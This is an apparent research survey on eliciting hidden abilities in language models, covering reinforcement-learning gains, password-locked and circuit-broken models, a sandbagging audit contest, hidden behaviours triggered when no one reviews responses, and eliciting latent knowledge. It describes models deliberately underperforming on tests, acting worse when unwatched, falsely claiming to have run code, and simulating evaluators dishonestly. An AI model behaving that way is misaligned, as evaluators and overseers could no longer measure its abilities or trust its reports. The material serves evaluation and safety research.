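One objection to Yue and colleagues' conclusion is that their training was too short or too narrow. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on roughly 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They penalised the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, and periodically replaced that version with a newer one so that learning could continue. The model's success rate on a single attempt rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding, and its average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8.

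These large gains do not settle the dispute, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the models over many attempts. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, since the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of box. The model made little progress on some harder puzzles, which they attribute to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. They suggest that more finetuning data may be necessary before reward training can help with those puzzles.

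Experiments with artificial tasks give clearer evidence, because researchers can control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of letters. They then rewarded it for correctly predicting the result of applying one function after another. The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had not seen together, and then to combine more than two. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training on the same data by next-token prediction had none of these effects.

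Yuan and colleagues report that reward training on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. This may reconcile their result with *OMEGA* (2025), in which models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills but usually failed on problems that needed two of them together. When a problem required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

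Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up with reward-trained models, when both get many samples per problem, only on tasks where the base models already do fairly well. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this with a model pretrained on short chains of symbol replacements. After reward training, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more samples. Rejection finetuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers, helped at first but then stopped improving the model.

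Making existing skills more reliable can look like creating a new one. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but a practical number of samples would rarely have produced the full solution.

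The strategies a model starts with still matter. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve disguised arithmetic problems of two to five steps. Some problems asked for the result of a calculation, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version learned to work forwards, one learned to work backwards, and one learned both but chose between them at random. All three scored about 80%.

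After reward training on problems of six to nine steps, the forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%. The version that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method suited which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge. Training on longer problems made the model more reliable at carrying out its existing methods, but training on problems of the original length did not help it with harder ones.

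### The dispute in 2026

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that it is still debated whether reward training teaches new reasoning abilities. They examined which token choices account for the improvement in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose success rate in one attempt on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reward training. They ran the base and trained models side by side on the same text, using the trained model's token whenever the two models' most likely next tokens differed and sampling from the base model otherwise. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%.

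So the base model could carry out most of the reasoning once something else made a few decisions for it. Those decisions were not easy to get from the base model alone. Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling, which gives extra weight to whole answers that are already probable under the base model. It helped a little on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME, so reward training had done more than make the base model's likely answers likelier. The mixture of the two models also kept more variety than the trained model, solving 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts compared with 61.4%, although running both models at every step takes more compute.

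The two sides partly measure different things. Ordinary reward training on mathematics mostly increases the frequency of solutions that the base model could already find with many samples. Reward training on tasks that combine known skills can produce solutions that the base model would almost never find. There is much less evidence that rewards alone can teach a model a fact it lacks or a wholly unfamiliar method. The controlled experiments all used small models, so they are weak evidence of what much longer training of the largest models can do.

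### Training when successes are too rare

If a model almost never succeeds, trainers can finetune it on a few demonstrations before using rewards. Cai and colleagues first sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find out what each model could solve. They then chose ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten just beyond what it could solve. They finetuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to these problems before continuing with GRPO.

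After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, across five models and three mathematics tests. Reward training without the demonstrations lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that a small number of demonstrations can make reward training much more useful. It does not show that rewards alone expand what a model can do, because the solutions came from a stronger model. Demonstrations may also be necessary for password-locked models if the hidden ability never appears in ordinary samples.

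Easier problems can serve the same purpose. In the 20-step example, a model that gets each step right half the time would solve a five-step problem about 3% of the time, which is often enough to earn rewards. What it learned could then help it solve longer problems. The problems should still be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, because a group of answers that are all right has no more effect than a group that are all wrong. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed difficulties and moved towards harder problems as the model improved.

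Another option is to reward partial success. Liu and colleagues rewarded each program according to the fraction of tests it passed. This helps only if partly successful answers lead towards fully successful ones, which did not happen when Šnajdr and colleagues rewarded letter overlap without reference material in the prompt.

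## Tests on models whose hidden abilities are known

When finetuning fails to produce a behaviour, either the model lacks the ability or the method did not bring it out. It is hard to tell which with an ordinary model, because nobody knows how well it could have done. Even when finetuning succeeds, as when several groups undid a model's safety training with a little of it, Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is not always clear whether the training revealed an ability the model still had or restored one it had lost. Researchers also know of only a few natural cases in which ordinary prompts missed an ability, which makes it hard to compare elicitation methods systematically.

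Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities in their password-locked models. A model's score with the password shows what it can do, so they could measure how much of that performance a method recovers without the password.

### Building a password-locked model

To lock a model, Greenblatt and colleagues finetuned it to imitate two others, a strong one when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker one otherwise. The training data were

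D_lock = {(x, y_weak)} ∪ {(password + x + password, y_strong)}

where x is a problem, y_weak is the weak model's solution and y_strong is the strong model's. The password was an ordinary sentence asking the reader to take care with the problem. Most of the examples with weak solutions had some other irrelevant text in its place, so the model had to learn to respond to this sentence in particular.

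They did this for four tasks:

| Task | Number of problems | Model they locked | Basis of the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Solving mathematics problems (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining the error in a piece of code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

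The researchers used separate problems to lock the models, elicit the abilities and test the result. They also trained the multiple-choice model to answer badly even after a correctly solved example, so that one such example in the prompt would not unlock it.

### How many demonstrations restore the ability

On the tasks with long answers, finetuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. This fits the idea behind EDL, since a choice among four options conveys at most 2 bits on average.

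The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. In code and mathematics, locked models finetuned on GPT-4 demonstrations scored nearly as well as they did with the password. In explaining errors, models finetuned on reference explanations still scored far below their password scores, probably because reward training had taught the strong model to write better explanations than the reference ones. Finetuning on the strong model's own explanations closed this gap.

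Using more demonstrations did not make up for their poor quality. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models became more accurate than Llama-7B, probably because they could not copy all of its mistakes. But they often scored far lower than they did with the password. The same could happen in real safety tests, such as Anthropic's test of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which finetuned it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result makes such a test weaker evidence.

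In one control, training a locked model on demonstrations from the weak model slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks. This was surprising because the locked model already imitates the weak model, so the demonstrations should have taught it nothing. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations, but it suggests that almost any further training can loosen this kind of lock a little. That might not be true of an ability that is hard to elicit for natural reasons.

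### Unlocking other subjects and other passwords

Testers may have good demonstrations for only some of the problems they care about. To see whether these would suffice, Greenblatt and colleagues finetuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one group of problems and tested them on the others. They grouped the mathematics problems by topic or difficulty and the multiple-choice questions by subject. They also locked one model on both code and mathematics, then trained it on only one.

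This usually recovered as much performance as demonstrations drawn from all the groups. It worked fully for mathematics, while the results for multiple-choice questions depended on the subject. It was about as effective when each group had its own password, but the models with several passwords were less well locked, especially when the groups were hard to tell apart, as with levels of difficulty. Some of the transfer between passwords may therefore come from locks that were never fully separate. Greenblatt and colleagues offer another interpretation, that answering correctly in general is more salient to the model than answering correctly in, say, biology.

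In one variation, the trigger was the problem's language and notation instead of a password. The model solved mathematics problems well in English but imitated the weak model when the problems were in Spanish and used a different notation. A few good solutions in Spanish were enough to unlock the hidden ability.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found a case where training on one task did not unlock a model's hidden ability on another. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. In a contest run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify those two. Cedar hid its ability on many tasks, while Oak hid it on only one, a set of computer-security challenges.

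For most of the tasks, finetuning Cedar on a single demonstration raised its scores on the other tasks. For example, finetuning on one solution to a science question raised Cedar's score on the security challenges by 17 points. Demonstrations from other tasks had no effect on Oak's hidden ability. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either model, although similar training had unlocked models in earlier studies.

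The two sets of results are compatible. In the main experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, the lock also covered the problems used for finetuning, so training on them worked against it. Oak performed normally on the other tasks, so training on demonstrations from them had little to correct. Testers who don't know what a model might be hiding can't tell which case applies, so they need demonstrations from the task they are worried about.

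### Rewards instead of demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues tried expert iteration for cases where nobody can supply good solutions but a program can recognise them. In each of 50 rounds, the model answered 640 problems once each, and they finetuned it on the best 64 answers. They also tried repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, using fresh answers from the updated model each time.

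Expert iteration and repeated DPO recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining errors. They did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, its outputs contained nothing useful to reward. As in ordinary reward training, the results depended on how often the model already produced good answers.

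Reward training often reached high accuracy in fewer steps when Greenblatt and colleagues first finetuned the models on a few solutions of middling quality from Pythia-7B. But the test may make reward training look better than it is. The weak models had learned to imitate the strong ones, so the locked models produced some answers worth rewarding. A model with a naturally hidden ability might produce none.

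### Other locks and other methods

A method that elicits hidden abilities from one kind of locked model may fail on another. For *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built password-locked models and circuit-broken models. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared several elicitation methods on both kinds in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. Each kind had a base version and an instruct version, which was finetuned to follow instructions.

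The two methods that changed only the text were prefilling, which writes the start of the model's answer for it, and giving five solved examples. The others changed the weights or internal values, and one of them simply added random noise to all the weights. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
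|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five examples | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Finetuning with LoRA | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Finetuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Attention heads are the units in an attention layer that each move information between positions in their own way. Niyigaba and colleagues compared the heads' activity when a model was asked to answer correctly with their activity when it was given a reason to answer wrongly. They selected heads whose activity had become less closely linked to that of the heads they normally vary with. Switching these heads off recovered more performance than switching off random ones. The method in the last row of the table builds on this by using correct demonstrations to train a small adjustment to each selected head.

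No method was best on all four models. Five examples worked well on the password-locked models but poorly on the circuit-broken ones. Prefilling gave the highest score on the circuit-broken base model but the lowest on the instruct version apart from random noise. A tester who had checked methods only on password-locked models could easily have trusted one that works poorly on circuit-broken models.

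Ordinary finetuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, given how well it worked for Greenblatt and colleagues. Too few demonstrations may explain this. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from a pool of 400 multiple-choice questions, and they report other runs with as few as 4 or 16. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations only for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points for full finetuning of the base model.

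The strong results for prompting also need caution. Greenblatt and colleagues say their own models are a poor test of prompting methods, because they made no special effort to lock them against clever prompts. When Niyigaba and colleagues used prompts to make ordinary models underperform, adding five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from about 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from about 24% to 16%. Finetuning with LoRA was more consistent, bringing all four models they tested to between 57% and 74%.

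Taylor and colleagues also found prompting unreliable. The team looking for hidden abilities tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, were unrelated to the tasks. Many prompts raised the scores of honest models at least as much as the scores of models that were hiding abilities.

### Are locks made by finetuning too easy to break?

One objection is that finetuning would be expected to remove a lock that finetuning added, since Jain and colleagues had easily reversed the effects of finetuning. A failure that arose naturally might be much harder to reverse.

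Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on small transformers with 18 million parameters. Each problem consisted of four digits and a list of functions to apply to them in order, drawn from a set of 32. With a password, the model had to apply every function correctly. Without it, the model had to treat 16 of the functions as if they left the digits unchanged. Some models were trained on this rule from the start. Others were first trained to apply all the functions correctly, then finetuned to follow the rule.

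The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. Among the models locked by finetuning, those locked with more data were also harder to unlock. So the objection is partly right, and the results for finetuned locks are somewhat optimistic. But a small number of demonstrations still unlocked every model.

This experiment varied only the timing of when the model learned the lock. Every lock was a simple password-based rule, whereas a natural failure could depend on the context in more complicated ways. The hidden ability was also unusually prominent, because the models had practised it directly whenever the password was present. Greenblatt and colleagues expect less prominent abilities could take many more demonstrations to elicit. The models that could recite biographies but not answer questions about them are an extreme example.

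### Absence and concealment can look the same

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five copies of Qwen3-8B, each with a different bad habit, such as agreeing with faulty reasoning or leaving out obvious risks. A copy showed its habit only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its responses. For each copy, they also trained a control model to behave well in every case. They tried ten standard kinds of prompt attack on all ten models, generating 100 responses per attack. The habits appeared at indistinguishable rates in the models that had them and in the controls.

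Finetuning did separate the models that already had the habit from their controls. Kane and colleagues trained each model on 450 plain examples of the habit but updated only a random 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model that already had the habit showed it more strongly after training than its control did. Updating too few parameters taught neither model the habit, and updating too many taught it to both. This is what we would expect if eliciting a behaviour takes less information than teaching it.

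The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search over a very large number of prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues measured how easily the model learned each behaviour with

R = (score after training a fraction p of the parameters) / (score after training all of them)

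With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours.

These experiments test tendencies rather than abilities, since any of the models could have shown the behaviour if trained to. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it misses a hidden behaviour or finds one that isn't there. A comparison of how quickly each model learned all five habits suggests that it can miss one, because the model with a hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished struggled to learn that habit too.

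A large gain from finetuning does not prove that a model was hiding something. In the contest described by Taylor and colleagues, training Cedar and Oak on one correct demonstration from a task restored their full hidden performance on that task, though the researchers tested this on Oak only after the contest had ended. But an honest model also gained 10 points on a set of science questions. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after a single demonstration. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves, which is closer to being taught the answer than to having an ability elicited.

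The size of the gain from finetuning could mislead even when a model was hiding something. Finetuning raised Oak's score on the security challenges by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The team looking for hidden abilities classified one of the five models correctly before it could use finetuning, and two afterwards. Taylor and colleagues conclude that restoring a model's performance may be easier than finding out whether it was sandbagging. Restoring the performance may be enough to judge how dangerous a model is.

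### How much a failed attempt should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a failed attempt should change a tester's mind. Let h be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let s be the probability that the method brings it out if it does. If the method never produces a false success, the probability that the model has the ability after a failed attempt is

h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + (1 − h)]

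Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden ability. If a method elicits such an ability 90% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it to about 9%. If the method works only 30% of the time, the probability is still about 41% after a failure, so the tester has learned little.

Tests on locked models are a way to estimate s, but there have been few of them. Taylor and colleagues restored the hidden performance of both sandbagging models in their main contest, but two successes out of two are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The estimate also applies only to abilities hidden in a similar way, and they warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

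Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what testers must show before they can use finetuning to put an upper limit on what a model might do. Underperformance need not be deliberate. For instance, a model might avoid harmful tasks, or imitate a person who would do the task badly. Whatever the cause, three things must be true:

- If the model underperforms in the final test, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
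- The training signal penalises the underperformance.
- Training then removes it, and the improvement carries over to the final test.

The first condition can fail even if testers divide their tasks at random. Suppose they split ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task lands in the test half, the model is never trained on the task where it underperforms. Oak's selective sandbagging is an example of this.

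The second condition fails when people can't demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. The Llama-7B demonstrations show the effect of weak demonstrators, but skilled demonstrators could cause the same problem if the model works best in ways that people don't. Redwood Research reports that in one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to imitate the experts might make it perform worse.

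The third condition can fail if there are too few demonstrations or if training can't easily elicit the ability. A sufficiently capable model might also resist the training.

Experiments with locked models can test the third condition directly, but Redwood Research points out that they can show only that a method recovers performance up to a level somebody has already observed. Researchers therefore cannot build a locked model to test for an ability that they have no way to bring out. Redwood Research still argues that a few tests with very different causes of underperformance would be fairly strong evidence, because the general reason to expect training to work does not depend much on the cause.

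### Making a bounded claim

A failed attempt to elicit an ability can still support a claim about particular people, methods and resources. Redwood Research distinguishes between what a person could get a model to do and what the model might do unprompted once deployed. For misuse, testers can compare themselves with the likely attackers. If a large, skilled team fails to elicit a dangerous ability, a lone attacker with the same access will probably fail too. This comparison holds only for a while because elicitation methods improve. Developers who keep the weights private can repeat the test as methods change, but they can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights.

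The AI Security Institute's protocol applies the same idea. It relates elicitation experiments to the technical skill, expertise and computing power of different kinds of attacker, and covers ordinary mistakes that can make an ability look absent. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, look for glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They report negative results too, so that colleagues know what has already failed.

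Testers can also overestimate a model. If they try 50 prompts on the same questions and report the best score, some of that score is luck. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- a handful, typically two to five, for exploring how the model behaves;
- about 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and settings;
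- the remaining 20–30% for the final score, which testers should not look at until they have finished adjusting.

Under the guidance, testers should also record every setting they tried and why they rejected it. These records matter most when elicitation fails, because other people can use them to judge whether the attempt was thorough enough for the result to be informative.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should require developers to justify their assumption that elicitation was adequate, and to halt development if they can't. It adds that many of the assumptions behind safety tests cannot currently be justified well. The experiments on locked models best support the assumption that elicitation was adequate when testers have good demonstrations of the exact task they are worried about. The support is weakest for tasks that no person can do well or judge reliably.

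A developer could therefore reasonably report that a model still scored below 10% on new problems of the same kind after finetuning on 500 correct solutions, and that the same procedure had restored the ability in most of a varied set of locked models of similar size. These results would not be enough to conclude that the model cannot solve such problems.

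## When training data determine the intended behaviour

A model can have every ability a target behaviour requires and still learn a different behaviour, because the training data fit both. The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues is a likely example. Causal inference, the study of what can be learned about causes and effects from data, gives exact conditions for when data fit only one answer and when they fit several.

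### Causal models and identification

A structural causal model describes a system by its variables and the functions that determine them. It consists of observed variables, background variables that it leaves unexplained, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A simple model of this has three variables, each equal to 0 or 1:

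- pedestrian: P = U, where the background variable U is 1 in 10% of moments;
- brake: B = P;
- light: L = B.

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, which here gives P → B → L.

An intervention, written do(L = 1), replaces one variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions alone. In ordinary driving, the light is on only when the driver is braking, so P(B = 1 | L = 1) = 1. If a mechanic wires the light to stay on, the driver still brakes only for pedestrians, so P(B = 1 | do(L = 1)) = 0.1.

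Now suppose we have only recordings of the brake and the light. They also fit a model in which the light makes the driver brake, and in that model P(B = 1 | do(L = 1)) is 1. Longer recordings would not distinguish the two models, because both generate the same data. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in every model that satisfies our assumptions and generates the same data, so the light's effect on braking is not identified. We could identify it by assuming that the light cannot influence the driver, or by switching the light on and recording what the driver does.

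### A criterion for a finite set of rules

The same idea applies to the rules that a model could learn from its training data. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, prove a simple version of it. Let H be a finite set of candidate rules, O the set of inputs for which we see the correct outputs, and τ(h) the property of rule h that we care about. Then τ is identified if and only if, for every pair of rules h and h′ in H,

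τ(h) ≠ τ(h′) implies h(x) ≠ h′(x) for at least one input x in O

To prove this, suppose two rules have the same outputs on O but differ in τ. Anyone who sees only those outputs must give the same value of τ for both rules, so that value is wrong for at least one of them. If there is no such pair, all the rules that fit the outputs have the same τ, so any of them gives the right value.

Luo and colleagues wrote the criterion for benchmarks, but the proof also works for training examples. τ(h) is then what the rule outputs on all the inputs somebody cares about. The criterion depends on the support, which is the set of inputs that the examples cover, and not on the number of examples. More data from the same support therefore cannot identify a target that is not yet identified.

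The example that 2 and 2 give 4 fits addition, multiplication and raising the first number to the power of the second, and a million copies of it would still fit all three. The inputs 1 and 3 are a contrast example, one on which rules that otherwise agree give different answers. They give 4 under addition, 3 under multiplication and 1 under the power rule. The inputs 3 and 1 give 4 under addition but 3 under both other rules, so they are enough to identify addition but not multiplication. Whether the data identify the target also depends on which rules are candidates. If we allow "add, unless a number is above 1,000", the data no longer identify addition until an example includes such a number.

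The criterion also shows how to choose examples. A set of inputs is sufficient if, for every pair of rules that disagree about the target, it contains at least one input on which their outputs differ. Luo and colleagues tried this on seven rules for answering logic questions. The ideal rule changes its answer when an edit to the question changes the correct answer, and keeps it otherwise. Another rule never changes its answer, and a third changes it after any edit. All seven rules give the same answers on unedited questions. Of the 36 combinations of question version, answer format and option labelling, two well-chosen ones were enough to tell the ideal rule from the rest.

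Real models showed a similar gap. Two small open models answered 62% of the unedited questions correctly, but responded correctly to the original and both kinds of edit in only 32% of cases. Some drop is inevitable because the stricter measure requires three correct responses instead of one.

### Questions that the labellers cannot answer

Finding a contrast example is not enough if nobody can label it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A prediction model takes the camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. If a plan leads to somebody placing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the model needs to represent this in some way to predict the footage correctly, and its owners would like it to tell them about the picture.

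Developers could finetune the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using situations simple enough for people to label confidently. At least two rules fit these labels. A direct translator reports what the prediction model represents about the vault, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both give the same answers in training and so have the same loss, but their answers differ when tampering fools the person. The labels therefore do not identify the direct translator by the finite criterion, however many there are.

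Labelling errors make the problem worse. Suppose people mislabel 1% of 10,000 yes-or-no answers in a way that the human simulator can predict. A direct translator can at best assign each label a 1% chance of being wrong, which gives a loss of about 0.08 bits per label, or about 800 bits in total. The human simulator avoids this loss, so training would favour it.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make the training labels cover harder questions. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label what really happened. These labels would rule out a simulator of an ordinary observer, but not one that draws the best possible conclusions from everything people understand about the world. AI assistants could extend people's understanding, but the prediction model might learn things faster than the assistants could explain them. People could instead adopt whatever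 model of the world predicts best, but it might not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond". Each proposal extends the labels to more questions, but each time they find a new rule that fits all the labels and fails beyond them. Because they are looking for methods that work in the worst case, their counterexamples show that failure is possible without showing that it is likely.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem into theorems. They distinguish a truthful answer, which is true, from an honest one, which reports what the model considers most probable. In suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem to be enough. But an evaluator can reward only what the evaluator takes to be true, which leads to two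 results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that does as well as possible in training simulates the evaluator, and is therefore dishonest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator of the evaluator.

One example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and then approve code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

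The second result assumes that training does not favour any of the models that perform optimally on the training data over the others. Real training methods do favour some models, so the theorem does not establish how often they would produce a simulator. It does show that a solution has to come from something other than correct labels on questions people can judge. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, to provide feedback.

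One could also add a term to the training objective that favours the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding answers that vary more with the prediction model's internal state, since a simulator would depend less on that state. But a model could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a human observer would consider possible. Its answers would vary a lot but give us no more information about the vault.

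*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) changes the labels instead. It trains a model on evaluations of varying quality, each marked with its quality, and then asks for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. If the evaluators disagree often enough, a model that imitates only one of them can't fit the labels. But none of the labels comes from an ideal evaluator, so two rules can agree at every quality level in the data and still disagree about what an ideal evaluator would say. The method therefore depends on the model extrapolating as intended.

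### Copying an expert who sees more

Demonstrations can also fail to determine the target behaviour when the demonstrator knows something that is missing from the data. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives the example of learning to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The drone records the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail lights the drivers respond to. The tail light is an unobserved confounder, a variable that influences both the demonstrator's action and its outcome.

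In a simplified version, let Z stand for the traffic situation, L for the tail light of the car in front and X for whether the driver accelerates, each equal to 0 or 1. The driver should accelerate exactly when Z and L match. The driver sees both and always acts correctly, which earns an average reward of 1. L matches Z half the time at random, so in the footage the driver accelerates half the time whatever the value of Z. An exact clone of this behaviour therefore accelerates at random and earns an average reward of 0.5. In this case no rule that uses only Z can do better, because Z carries no information about whether Z and L match.

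Zhang and colleagues prove when copying does work. Let Y be the reward, which the data do not record. Take the causal diagram and delete every arrow that leaves the action X. A set of variables Z meets the π-backdoor criterion if the imitator can observe all of them and the remaining diagram implies that

Y and X are independent, given Z

Z therefore accounts for every connection between the action and the reward except the action's own effects. By the theorem, an imitator can match the expert's performance in every causal model with that diagram if and only if such a set exists. If one exists, the imitator chooses actions with the probabilities P(X | Z) found in the data. In the motorway example, no such set exists because the path X ← L → Y connects the action and the reward through the unobserved tail light. If the tail light affected the reward only through the driver's action, Z would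 be enough.

Suppose a company finetunes a language model on transcripts of helpline staff who could see each customer's account, but the transcripts don't include the account details. The model can learn how often the staff approved refunds and how they phrased their replies, but not which customers were owed a refund. More transcripts would make it better at copying the staff's overall behaviour without making its decisions more accurate. Adding the account details to the prompts could solve the problem.

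### Imitability and identifiability

An outcome is imitable if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) can reproduce the expert's results using only the available data and assumptions. This can be possible even when the data don't determine what the results are. Suppose an action affects the reward through one intermediate step, there are no hidden common causes, and nobody records the reward. Choosing each action as often as the expert does will reproduce the expert's rewards exactly, although we cannot work out those rewards from the data.

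We can sometimes calculate how well any policy would do even when no available policy can match the expert. If a hidden variable influences both action and reward, but we can record the reward and the step between action and reward, we can use a standard formula to calculate this. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the expert always succeeds, while every available policy succeeds half the time.

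Sometimes the numbers in the data make imitation possible even though the diagram does not guarantee it. In another example, an expert chooses action 0 in 82% of cases and action 1 in the rest, and succeeds 82% of the time. Copying those frequencies would succeed only about 70% of the time, because the expert's choices reflect hidden information. But the data are enough to work out that always choosing action 0 would succeed 82% of the time, which matches the expert's results even though the expert behaves differently.

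Further assumptions can also make up for missing information. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, consider airline prices. The staff who set them know about seasonal events that the data omit, and fluctuating costs that the staff don't know about also affect the recorded prices. They assume that this second influence simply adds noise to the action, and that noise at moments at least k steps apart is independent. The best imitator π_h, which uses the history h_t up to time t, then satisfies

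E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

where a_t is the recorded action. In other words, the imitator's errors must average zero given what had happened k steps earlier, before the current noise began. With suitable data this identifies the best imitator, but not the seasonal information that the staff had.

### When extra information makes imitation worse

Leaving a variable out can also help. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the motorway problem in which the imitator could also see whether the car on the left was braking, although the speed of the car in front was enough for perfect imitation. The left-hand car's braking depended partly on the weather, which also affected the reward. An imitator that used the braking therefore made its own speed depend on the weather in a way that the expert's speed had not. The distance between its reward distribution and the expert's was 0.29, compared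 with 0.002 for an imitator that ignored the left-hand car.

De Haan and colleagues call a related failure causal misidentification, in which the imitator mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. A driving model whose input includes the dashboard's brake indicator may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule works well on recordings of the expert, but on the road the light stays off until the model brakes.

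A model can predict held-out demonstrations better than another and still behave worse. In an experiment on simulated driving, some models also received the car's recent positions as input. They predicted unseen recordings of the expert better than models without this history, but when driving they covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The history helps with prediction because drivers mostly keep doing what they have just been doing.

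Recordings of the expert may contain the evidence needed to rule out the dashboard light as a cause of braking. If the light comes on even slightly after the driver starts to brake, the recordings include moments when the driver is braking and the light is still off. Such moments are rare, so ignoring them barely reduces a model's accuracy. This may be why, in de Haan and colleagues' tests, some models with misleading extra inputs caught up after many more demonstrations, while others never did.

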